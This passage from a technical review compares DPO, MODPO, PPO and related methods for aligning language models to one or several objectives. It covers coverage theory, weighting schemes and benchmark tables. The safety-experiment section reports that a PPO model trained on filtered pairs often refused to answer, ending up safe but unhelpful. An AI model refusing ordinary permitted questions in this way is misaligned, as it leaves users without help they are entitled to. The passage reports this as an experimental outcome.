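Local coverage applies a similar limit, C_ε, only to models whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε. It is easier to satisfy because models further from the reference model don't have to meet the limit.

Global coverage is an extreme requirement. It must hold even for a model that always gives the reference model's least likely response, so C_glo must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵ sequences of just ten tokens.

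Let J be the true reward minus the KL penalty. Song and colleagues show that if DPO's implied reward has mean squared error e_DPO on the reference model's responses, then under global coverage

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{e_{\mathrm{DPO}}}\big)$$

For reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, whose mean squared error is e_reward, local coverage is enough:

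$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{e_{\mathrm{reward}}}\big), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

where R' is the largest absolute reward that the reward model can give. The value of ε follows from a simple argument. The trained model must do at least as well as the reference model on the learned reward minus the KL penalty, and its learned reward can be at most 2R' higher. Its KL divergence is therefore at most 2R'/β.

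Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Song and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. A DPO model can fit the rewards of the other two with the same tiny error on each and still put some probability on the third. If β = 0.1 and both implied rewards are too low by 0.01, the third response gets about 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, so J is minus infinity.

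The theorem describes a worst case. It shows only that such a bad solution exists, not that training will find it. A real language model also gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence is finite. Still, the theorem refutes the common belief that the algebra makes DPO and reinforcement learning equivalent in practice. That equivalence would require the learned reward to be right for every possible response, and supervised learning usually gets it right only on average, over responses like those in the data.

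Reinforcement learning also fails in the three-response case if the reward model can give the missing response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, since developers routinely clip or normalise them, but DPO has no separate reward to clip. Even with bounded rewards, C_ε can grow exponentially with ε, so local coverage does not guarantee good results.

Other offline methods may need less coverage than DPO. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) draws on a theorem about RPO, an offline method with an added guard against over-optimisation. According to the theorem, RPO can perform comparably to any model that the dataset covers well, even if the data cover other models badly. The offline guarantee in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) doesn't require such a guard, but it still depends on a coefficient that measures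 how well the data cover the relevant models. MODPO has no such guard, so the RPO result doesn't apply to it.

### Generalising to unseen responses

The three-response example treats each response as separate. But language models share parameters across responses, so training on a and b also changes the probability of c. If a and b each have some of the qualities that make c good, MODPO could raise c's probability even though c is not in the training data.

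Song and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They created 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the unseen best response more likely, while the logged preferred responses became less likely. The 50 logged responses varied in all 16 features, so the data covered everything the reward depended on.

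They then removed the shared features and used 500 unrelated responses, half of them in the data. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information on whether those responses were good. Coverage of features can therefore replace coverage of exact responses, but only if the features capture the reward, which is hard to check for a large model.

### A hybrid remedy

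Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) to control drift towards unseen responses. Each training step computes the DPO loss on logged pairs and has the current model generate new responses to some prompts. HyPO uses the new responses only to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model, which it adds to the loss as a penalty. Nobody labels or scores them, so HyPO needs no reward model or value function. Generating them does require some of the sampling computation that DPO avoids.

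On Reddit summarisation, with three random seeds, HyPO moved less far from the reference model and won more comparisons judged by GPT-4:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

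The fall in KL divergence is clear at both sizes. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model because the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points for each method. In a separate test on general chat, only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were trained. HyPO scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, against 7.75 for DPO, but the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another chat benchmark, HyPO's length-controlled win rate was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model.

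HyPO still had a lower win rate on summarisation than published PPO results. Song and colleagues accept that coverage may therefore not explain everything, and suggest that learned reward models might generalise better. The three-response example suggests another reason. Adding HyPO's penalty to the MODPO loss would favour the starting model over all others with the same loss, because its KL divergence is zero. That would prevent a drift towards a bad c, but training would never find a good one, since the new samples have no scores.

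Collecting better data addresses the problem more directly. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses training in rounds, where each improved model generates the next set of pairs, which therefore covers good responses better. It also proves that a suitable sampling rule, computed before training, can secure near-optimal coverage for all later rounds. An offline dataset can therefore have good coverage, but few public preference datasets were collected with such a rule.

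### Coverage with several objectives

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give an offline guarantee for several objectives, each with its own M preference pairs. They assume every reward is a linear function of known features. For each objective, they measure how much the features of paired responses differ in the direction where they vary least. If paired responses never differ in some feature, the data contain no information about its effect on the reward.

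Their bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, but it also contains a factor that depends on the objective with the worst coverage. A million varied pairs for helpfulness therefore can't make up for harmlessness pairs that are all alike. The theorem applies to their own algorithm, which is pessimistic in that it penalizes models whose high scores the data don't support. MODPO isn't pessimistic, so its error may exceed the bound.

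The online version replaces pessimism with optimism, so the model tries uncertain responses and new human feedback corrects its mistakes. Its guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the coverage of a fixed dataset. Ordinary multi-objective PPO also generates new responses, but its reward models stay fixed. The bound for the online version contains a factor that can grow like a power of exp(1/β), and exp(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

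*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves that models optimal for the estimated rewards are approximately Pareto-optimal for the true ones. The permitted error grows with the estimation error and with the range of weights the guarantee covers. Lee and colleagues have a related result for a single model that takes the weights in its prompt. If its weighted return is close to the best possible at every weight, the model is approximately Pareto-optimal wherever all the weights are positive. Neither result establishes whether MODPO or PPO will have the smaller error.

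### Limits of linear weighting

Both methods use weighted sums, so neither reaches the parts of a front that bend inward. The front has no such parts if the available models include random mixtures, because a mixture that answers like one model half the time and like another otherwise has average scores halfway between theirs. *Panacea* (2024) proves that linear weighting recovers the whole front when the set of attainable scores is convex, as it is when mixtures are available. A model class rich enough for the equivalence proof would normally contain these mixtures, so this limitation matters mainly for models with restricted capacity.

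Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that weighted sums hide important cases. They instead maximise one objective while keeping the others above chosen floors. In one of their toy problems, prompts x and responses y are numbers between 0 and 1, and the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). A weighted sum is always highest at y = 0 or y = 1, so it never selects a response in between. But for any response in between, some random mix of 0 and 1 has a better average on both objectives, so excluding those responses loses no useful trade-off.

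Their own formula for the best model also contains a weighted sum, but it sums probabilities of being preferred instead of rewards, and the floors determine the weights. The constraint gives users another way to ask for a trade-off, and some may find it easier to set a minimum level of safety than a weight. It doesn't by itself reach models that no choice of weights could produce.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) attributes the narrow fronts of the methods it compares to linear weighting, and says that the main objective dominates MODPO's training. In the ideal case, the choice of main objective does not change the optimum. With poor data coverage or limited training, the main objective could still dominate, but this would be because training failed to reach the shared optimum, not because of linear weighting.

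Average scores can still be the wrong goal. A model that refuses half the time and answers recklessly the other half may have the same averages as one that always answers carefully. A developer might also care most about the worst objective, which a fixed weighted sum doesn't express. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a smooth version of the Tchebyshev measure, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that, for small problems with a finite table of states and under mild conditions, each set of weights leads to a unique Pareto-optimal result that changes gradually with the weights.

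Xiong and Singh handle non-linear goals by solving a series of linear problems. After each one, they check which objectives still fall short of a target region and shift the weights towards them. They tested this with PPO-trained models on harmlessness and helpfulness, using a goal that rewards balance. At equal weights, their method ended 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 for Rewarded Soups and 0.103 for MOD, which combines the models' next-token predictions. On harmlessness and humour, MOD nearly matched their method at three of the five weightings. Each step needs only the best model for a weighted sum, so in principle MODPO could supply that model instead of PPO.

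## Later comparisons, including newer reinforcement learning methods

Two studies published after the MODPO paper trained both MODPO and multi-objective PPO, with conflicting results. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, found that MODPO did better when three objectives had equal weights. In experiments by He and colleagues, MODPO's hypervolume was less than half of PPO's, but they trained MODPO at only one weight vector. Lee and colleagues compared a newer PPO method with PPO run separately at each weight vector, but did not include MODPO as a baseline.

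| Study | Model | Weight vectors | Scorer | PPO tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | One (equal weights) for both methods | Training reward models | Setup of *Safe RLHF*, no search described | Neither dominates, MODPO has the higher sum |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Five for PPO, one for MODPO | Training reward models | One set of values, listed for their own method | Hypervolume 9.05 for PPO, 3.75 for MODPO |
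| Lee and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Eleven for PPO, no MODPO | Training reward models | KL coefficient 0.2, KL target 3 | A single new model matches or exceeds PPO in the plots |

Testing the original claim requires tuning PPO and MODPO over the same full set of weights, which none of the three runs did. In the two studies that include both methods, they were only baselines, so the researchers had little reason to tune them.

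### Three objectives at equal weights

Shen and colleagues trained for helpfulness, truthfulness (whether the facts are right) and honesty (whether the response makes gaps in the model's knowledge clear). They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated by a language model. For each objective, they paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with the lowest-rated one, which gave 50,800 to 59,200 pairs per objective. They also trained reward models for the three objectives and used them to score the final responses. For PPO, they normalised the three reward signals and combined them with equal weights.

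The paper's own method, Multi-Action-Head DPO, is also offline. It keeps one shared network but gives each objective its own output layer, the part that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Training on a preference pair labelled for honesty updates the honesty layer and the shared network, but not the other output layers. After training, the developer can average the layers' outputs in any proportions, so changing the balance between objectives requires no retraining.

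These are the averages over three runs:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| Multi-objective PPO | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
| DPO soups | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 1.15 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| Multi-head DPO, equal mix | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

The PPO model is the most helpful, but the MODPO model is more honest and truthful, so neither dominates the other. The multi-head model dominates the MODPO model but not the PPO model. All the standard deviations are below 0.01, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

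The sums are harder to reconcile with the theory. At equal weights, PPO is trained to increase this kind of sum, apparently using the same reward models that were used for the final scoring. Yet it improved the sum over the starting model by only a third as much as MODPO did. If both methods had come close to their shared optimum, only a difference in reward scale or in the KL penalty could produce such a gap.

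Reward scale may explain part of this result. Normalising changes how much a point on each scorer counts, so equal weights in training may not weight the reported scores equally. Compared with MODPO, PPO scored 0.059 higher on helpfulness and 0.142 lower on honesty and truthfulness combined. PPO's model is therefore better only if a point of helpfulness counts at least 2.4 times as much as a point of honesty or truthfulness. Normalisation could produce that ratio if the helpfulness scores varied much less than the others.

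Scale doesn't easily explain why PPO fell below the starting model on honesty and truthfulness. The three objectives are positively correlated in the evaluation data (0.715 for helpfulness and honesty, 0.490 for helpfulness and truthfulness, and 0.744 for honesty and truthfulness). If scores follow a normal distribution, training on any mix of positively correlated rewards should raise all of them. Even with all the weight on helpfulness, truthfulness should rise by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation gained in helpfulness. This reasoning may fail if the correlations come mostly from differences between prompts, because PPO only changes the responses to a given prompt.

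Another experiment in the study makes it seem more likely that the PPO run was poor. Shen and colleagues had the starting model generate five continuations at each sentence or paragraph break, and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. The resulting responses scored 0.671 for helpfulness, almost the same as PPO's, but 0.405 for honesty and 0.279 for truthfulness. Comparing this method directly with the trained models isn't fair, because it uses a scorer during generation. But it shows that the starting model can produce responses about as helpful as PPO's and far more honest, and a good PPO run should have found some of them.

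Shen and colleagues instead suggest that PPO did badly because it combined three objectives into one number, while their method kept them separate. But MODPO also optimises a fixed weighted sum, and it beat the starting model on all three objectives, so the weighted sum can't be the whole cause. I would put more weight on the possibility that PPO was poorly tuned, since they mention no search over learning rates or KL penalties for that run.

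The missing search is the simpler explanation.

This is also a weak test because the objectives hardly conflict. Helpfulness and honesty disagreed on only 24.2% of samples, whereas Lee and colleagues found that harmlessness and helpfulness disagreed on about 74% of pairs, though the two groups may have counted differently. In the multi-head model, every mixture of two or three output layers scored higher on all three objectives than any single layer did. For example, the helpfulness layer alone scored 0.631 for helpfulness, while an equal mix of the helpfulness and honesty layers scored 0.641. Because the Pareto front is so small, running both methods at more weights would add little.

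Shen and colleagues also built a harder set of 7,500 pairs, in which the more helpful response is always the less honest one. The starting model's scores did not change, so evidently only the training data differed, not the test prompts. Ordinary DPO on the pooled labels fell to 0.340 for helpfulness and 0.073 for honesty. MODPO scored 0.613 and 0.339, and DPO soups scored 0.607 and 0.350, both above the starting model. This experiment would have been a better setting for comparing MODPO with PPO, but it did not include a PPO run.

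On other tasks, MODPO was not always the best offline method. In mathematics, where the second objective was engaging explanation, it had about the same accuracy as the multi-head model (0.728 against 0.725) but much lower engagement (0.737 against 0.873). In a tutoring task, ordinary DPO on pooled pairs matched MODPO's accuracy and beat it on engagement (0.446 against 0.360). Offline methods can therefore differ from each other as much as MODPO differs from PPO, so a result for one may not apply to the others.

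### MODPO at a single weight vector

He et al. used MODPO as a baseline for Multi-Objective Control (MOC), a PPO method that trains one model for all weightings and writes the weights in front of each prompt. MOC combines the usual weighted sum of rewards with a penalty that applies when the average rewards differ from the weights by more than a set tolerance. At weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the penalty pulls the average normalised rewards towards 0.3 and 0.7. An average response scores 1 on their scale, so the penalty can pull rewards down as well as up. They accept this because they want responses that match the user's request rather than the highest possible scores.

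The two goals can conflict, so MOC readjusts their weights during training. It looks for the weighted average of the two gradients with the smallest length. If that length isn't zero, a small step in the resulting direction improves both goals. For example, if the gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the shortest average takes 20% of the first and 80% of the second. This gives (0.4, 0.8), and a small step in that direction improves both goals equally.

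This calculation takes a lot of computation because a full gradient has one entry for every trainable parameter. He and colleagues replace the gradients with advantages, which are PPO's existing estimates of how much better than expected each response was. They present the result as an upper bound on the original length. The last step of their proof seems to have the inequality backwards, because it drops a factor (one over a probability) that is at least 1. For a single response, both terms share this factor, so dropping it doesn't change the best proportions.

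In their small demonstration, an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, and the best trade-offs all add up to 100 items. Ordinary PPO on a weighted sum mostly ended up with one resource, whatever the weights, which they count as poor control. But collecting only one resource is how an agent maximises the weighted sum here. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, gathering only wood is worth 60, only fishing 40 and an even split 50. Any method that maximises a weighted sum, including MODPO, would do the same on a straight front. With language models, the KL penalty softens this effect, because the penalty is larger for a model that moves all the way to one end of the front.

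The language-model experiments used prompts from HH-RLHF. These are the hypervolumes, with the number of weight vectors behind each:

| Method | Weight vectors | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 11 | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Rewards-in-Context (RiC) | 11 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Multi-objective PPO | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 6.10 | 8.91 |
| MODPO | 1 | Not run | 3.75 |

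He and colleagues trained MODPO only at equal weights because training it takes a lot of compute, and they conclude that MOC significantly outperforms it. The MODPO figure comes from a separate table, but that table repeats the same values for MOC and RiC, so both tables evidently use the same reference point. However, the number of weightings differs between the methods, which accounts for much of the gap.

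As a rough estimate, suppose the PPO front is a straight line whose ends each match the reference point on one objective. A model in the middle of the line then covers half the area between the line and the reference point. Its share is larger if the front bulges outward, if the reference point is further away, or if the front consists of only five models. So if the equal-weight MODPO model had matched its PPO counterpart, and both were in the middle of the front, the MODPO model's hypervolume should have been at least 4.5. The reported 3.75 suggests that it was worse than the PPO model at the same weights.

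The suggestion is weak, because equal weights don't have to produce a model in the middle. On the same straight line, a model 29% of the way along covers only 41% of the area, which is the percentage MODPO achieved relative to PPO. The individual scores of the two equal-weight models would settle the question better than any hypervolume, but scores at one weight vector can't show how much of the front MODPO covers.

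He and colleagues also object that MODPO doesn't consider Pareto optimality during training, because it optimises one weighted combination of objectives for each model. Ordinary multi-objective PPO does the same, so the objection gives no reason to expect MODPO to do worse than PPO.

The table contains a more useful comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised training. RiC, the supervised method, came within about 2% of multi-objective PPO on both pairs of objectives, though it had the advantage of eleven weights against PPO's five. Even so, a large inherent advantage of PPO over methods that only imitate good responses should have been visible here, unless this PPO baseline was also poorly tuned.

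MOC did much better than RiC, and the gap grew with a third objective. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as the objectives, and the same eleven weight vectors for both methods, MOC had a hypervolume of 50.3 and RiC had 27.6. The average Kendall correlation between an objective's weight and its reward was 0.66 for MOC and 0.33 for RiC. These results compare one PPO method with one supervised method and don't include MODPO.

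Reinforcement learning alone doesn't account for MOC's success. He and colleagues removed each of its two goals in turn, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Training goal | Hypervolume | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 10.91 | 0.96 |
| Weighted sum only | 6.33 | 0.56 |
| Penalty only | 1.87 | 0.02 |

The middle row is a PPO model that takes its weights from the prompt and is trained only to maximise the weighted sum. It often put its responses in the wrong order, so it didn't learn to follow the weights well. The penalty never rewards a model for scoring above the target, yet adding it raised hypervolume by 72%, probably because it made the model behave differently at different weights. A single-model method can therefore fail by ignoring the weights in the prompt, even if its optimiser is good. Classical PPO and MODPO avoid this failure by training a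 separate model for each weight vector.

### PPO on the weights it serves worst

MAESTRO, the single-model PPO method of Lee and colleagues, also puts the weights in the prompt. Earlier single-model methods drew their training weights from a distribution fixed in advance, whereas MAESTRO keeps moving the distribution towards the weights where its results are worst:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\boldsymbol\alpha}\;\mathbb E_{\mathbf w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\big[J_{\mathbf w}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

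Here J_w is the average weighted reward at weight vector w, and Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random numbers that sum to 1. With two objectives, α = (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) concentrates on balanced ones, and (0.5, 0.5) favours the ends. The minimisation over α acts as an adversary that looks for badly served weights. Each round of training goes as follows:

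1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution, have the model respond, and score the responses.
2. Turn each score into a soft rank within the batch, and combine the ranks using the weights.
3. Shift the distribution towards weights with poor results, by multiplying each entry of α by exp(−ηg). Here g estimates how quickly the average result would improve if that entry grew, and η is usually 0.1.
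4. Draw weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and make an ordinary PPO update on the raw weighted rewards.

The soft rank stops an objective with large scores from dominating the adversary. If three responses score 2, 0 and −1, their soft ranks are about 0.92, 0.43 and 0.16. If they score 20, 0 and −10, the soft ranks are about 1, 0.5 and 0, so a tenfold increase in scale barely changes the result. Lee and colleagues found that a simpler rescaling worked almost as well, so most of the gains don't depend on the soft rank.

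The adversary looks for low returns, which don't always indicate poor training. On a front with models at (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), the best possible weighted return is 4 when all the weight is on one objective and 3 when the weights are equal. An adversary that uses only returns would keep sending the model back to equal weights, even after it had reached the best compromise there. An adversary that measured the distance from the best attainable return would avoid this, but nobody knows that value beforehand.

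MAESTRO's adaptive distribution matched or beat three fixed distributions on two pairs of objectives. The fixed distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness in HH-RLHF, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. On the BeaverTails questions, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.59, about 12% above that of Bone Soups.

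Lee and colleagues also report that MAESTRO matches or exceeds separate PPO runs at eleven weightings, while using slightly less computing time than the average PPO run. They base the performance claim on plotted fronts. They describe the separate runs as an oracle in ideal settings, meaning the best that any method could do at each weight.

Each separate PPO run optimises the objective for one weight vector, so if it were a true oracle, a model shared across all weight vectors could at most match it. Where MAESTRO lies outside the PPO front, either the separate runs stopped short of their optimum or MAESTRO moved further from the starting model. Both are plausible, since plots of reward don't control for KL divergence.

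The study didn't include MODPO, but if one PPO run can improve on the front of eleven ordinary ones, matching the ordinary front is a lower standard for MODPO than it seemed. BeaverTails also supplied the questions for MODPO's safety experiments, but Zhou and colleagues used a different starting model, so their MODPO models can't be placed on MAESTRO's plots. Adding MODPO to this experiment, with the same eleven weights, starting model and scorers, would be a much better test than any published one.

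Another result suggests that MAESTRO learned to respond to weights rather than just memorising a set of trade-offs. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on one pair of objectives and changed only the text at the start of the prompt to name another pair. The trained model's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the starting model's did with the same instructions. MODPO has no equivalent, because each of its models is trained for a single trade-off.

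### Online DPO and other single models

MO-ODPO is much like MAESTRO, but it trains with online DPO instead of PPO and draws its weights from a fixed distribution. According to Lee and colleagues, MO-ODPO requires the range of each reward in advance, and its developers tuned the weight distribution separately for each task to avoid mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose most of their variety.

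A collapsed front from such a method would be poor evidence against DPO, because MAESTRO's own PPO training also produced a collapsed front when Lee and colleagues used a badly chosen fixed distribution of weights. A bad choice of weights can ruin either kind of training, so an experiment that compares online DPO with PPO has to tune the weight distribution for both.

Panacea uses low-rank adapters, small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen model, and sets some of the scaling factors in each adapter equal to the user's weights. During training, it samples these weights evenly across all trade-offs, with extra emphasis on the ends. In the BeaverTails and HH-RLHF plots of Lee and colleagues, MAESTRO dominates both Panacea and RiC. This comparison concerns how best to build one adjustable model, which MODPO doesn't attempt.

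### Better merging of PPO models

*Evolutionary Soups*, by Kong and colleagues, improves on Rewarded Soups without further reinforcement learning. It starts from the same single-objective PPO models, each stored as a low-rank adapter on a shared frozen model, but mixes them in varying rather than fixed proportions. Kong and colleagues argue that the best proportions differ between layers of the network and between prompts, because a risky question and a harmless one offer different trade-offs.

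They therefore train a small gating network, which reads the model's internal state at each layer and decides how much of each expert to use there. An evolutionary algorithm finds good gating networks:

1. Start with a population of random gating networks.
2. Create new ones by combining the parameters of two parents and adding random noise.
3. Score parents and offspring on a fresh batch of prompts, with one score per objective.
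4. Discard every network that another one dominates.
5. From the rest, repeatedly keep the one that adds most to the hypervolume, until the population is full.

When a user supplies a weight vector, the system picks the gating network with the best score for those weights. Using fresh prompts in step 3 reduces the chance of picking a mediocre network by luck, because such a network is unlikely to keep scoring well on new batches.

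Kong and colleagues report that, across three tasks, their method had the best hypervolume, linear utility and Tchebyshev utility among methods that a user can adjust without retraining, with an improvement of about 20%. The hypervolume result is partly due to the algorithm selecting for hypervolume, so the lead in linear utility, the weighted sum of the rewards, is more informative for a comparison with PPO and MODPO.

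They also found that setting the mixing proportions equal to the user's weights left up to 24.7% of the attainable utility unused on the summarisation task. When MODPO beats soups mixed this way, the mixing rule may therefore explain part of the gap. This applies to the equal-weights table of Shen and colleagues, where MODPO led DPO soups by only about 4% in the sum.

The gain from better mixing isn't an argument for reinforcement learning, though, because the gating networks only need adapters that share a frozen model. A developer could train the experts offline with DPO and evolve the gating networks in the same way. The evolutionary search would still have to generate and score new responses, but it would update only the small gating networks.

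## Single-objective studies of DPO against well-tuned PPO and online training

Single-objective comparisons of offline and online training cover more tasks, and usually involve more tuning, than the multi-objective experiments. Online training generally performs better. The gap ranges from less than a point, averaged over eleven benchmarks, to DPO failing completely on programming problems. None of these studies includes MODPO, so they are only indirect evidence about it, but they help separate the effect of the loss from the effects of data, tuning and sampling.

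### Dialogue, code and safety

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on the HH-RLHF dialogues. Average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.532 for the starting model's responses, 0.611 for DPO's and 0.718 for PPO's. GPT-4 compared DPO and PPO responses to 100 prompts, preferring PPO on 42 and DPO on 30, with 28 ties. That difference could be due to chance, but human raters preferred PPO by a similar margin, 45 to 29.

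The gap was much larger on programming. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems and the PPO model 22.4%. The DPO model solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, so it was not exposed to errors in a reward model. PPO lacks this advantage in dialogue, because helpfulness and harmlessness have no such tests.

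The safety experiment is the closest to a multi-objective one. Each response pair in its dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, which Xu and colleagues merged into a single preference. The preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They then scored the trained models separately for helpfulness (higher is better) and harm (lower is better).

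| Training | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO, starting model first trained on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| PPO, pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 5.88 | −9.12 | 92.6% |
| PPO, pairs of two safe responses removed as well | −8.04 | −4.51 | 94.9% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO, starting model first trained on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
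| The same, pairs of two unsafe responses removed | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same, pairs of two safe responses removed as well | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

The PPO model in the second row beats every offline DPO model on all three measures. Depending on the training pairs, DPO could produce a fairly helpful model or a fairly safe one, but not one that was both.

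With both kinds of pairs removed, DPO did better than PPO on all three measures, although DPO apparently had the better starting model. PPO's reward model learned only about safety from the remaining data, and the PPO model often refused to answer. The paper's main results also use the filtered DPO model, which is safe but unhelpful. The DPO model in the table row above it was more helpful than the first PPO model, so the usual conclusion that PPO was both safer and more helpful depends partly on which versions one compares.

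### Data quality and the choice of algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* measures the two effects separately. It trains a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on the same pairs, using five preference datasets, and evaluates the results on eleven benchmarks. PPO also generates responses to the same prompts but gets no extra labels.

DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 on the worst dataset to 61.0 on the best. PPO's lead over DPO on the same dataset ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. The choice of data therefore affected scores several times as much as the choice of algorithm. A small change to the labels had a similar effect to changing the algorithm. DPO scored 61.0 when responses were rated on separate qualities and the ratings were averaged, and 60.3 when each response had a single overall rating.

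The averages combine gains and losses for PPO, which was 2.9 points better than DPO on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness, where DPO led on four of the five datasets. PPO's mean lead on safety was 2.3 points, but nearly all of it came from one dataset of chatbot comparisons, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four, the difference was less than a point.

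UltraFeedback was the exception for truthfulness, with PPO scoring 71.5, DPO 69.3 and the starting model 56.6. Shen and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for their comparison with MODPO, but their PPO model became less truthful than its starting model. Although they used a different model and different tests, the contrast makes it more likely that their PPO run was poor.

PPO can also use reward models and unlabelled prompts, which ordinary DPO can't. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, although the overall average rose by only 0.6 points. PPO training on unlabelled mathematics prompts with a large reward model raised accuracy to 62%, from 46% before preference training. MODPO could benefit from larger scorers for its margin, but would apply them only to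 logged responses.

Both methods do worse when trained on narrow data. When Xu and colleagues trained on just one helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF, PPO's gain over the starting model fell from 0.186 to 0.070 and DPO's from 0.083 to 0.012. PPO's gain fell by a larger amount, but DPO lost a larger share of its gain, about 86% compared with 62%.

### PPO settings that mattered

Xu and colleagues attribute many of PPO's poor results in earlier work to its settings. They tested three changes, adding them one after another. Advantage normalisation gives PPO's advantage estimates a similar spread in every batch. A larger batch averages out more of the sampling noise. The third change slowly moves the reference model towards the model being trained, using a running average of the parameters, so that the KL penalty doesn't hold the trained model too close to its starting point.

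| Version | Dialogue reward | Introductory programming | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With a large batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With the averaged reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

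Basic PPO made the programming model much worse, and the three changes together more than doubled its success rate at every level. In dialogue, they added only 0.012, but basic PPO was already well ahead of DPO without them. A multi-objective study of helpfulness and harmlessness therefore does not necessarily have a weak PPO baseline if it leaves these changes out.

The strength of the KL penalty mattered much more in dialogue. PPO scored 0.720 at β = 0.05 and 0.718 at β = 0.1, but only 0.629 at β = 0.2. DPO scored 0.609, 0.611 and 0.597 at the same values, so PPO lost most of its lead at β = 0.2. He et al. and Lee et al. also used a coefficient of 0.2 for multi-objective PPO, but it wasn't necessarily too strong there, because the penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards.

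MODPO and multi-objective PPO share an optimum only if both measure the KL penalty from the same fixed model. With the averaged reference model, which moves during training, PPO solves a different problem and may end further from its starting point than MODPO would. The averaged reference model hardly affected the score for dialogue, but a comparison that uses it should report KL divergence.

Xu and colleagues didn't tune PPO and DPO quite equally. They chose the best PPO checkpoint on validation data. They tried several batch sizes and β values for DPO but list only one learning rate. A better DPO run might have narrowed the gap, but it probably wouldn't have raised DPO's score on CodeContests from 0% to PPO's 22.4%.

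PPO can still fail with a good reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 61.3 before preference training, 64.1 after DPO, and 65.8 after PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the PPO training mix reduced the average to 58.9, below the score before preference training.

### Explanations for the gap

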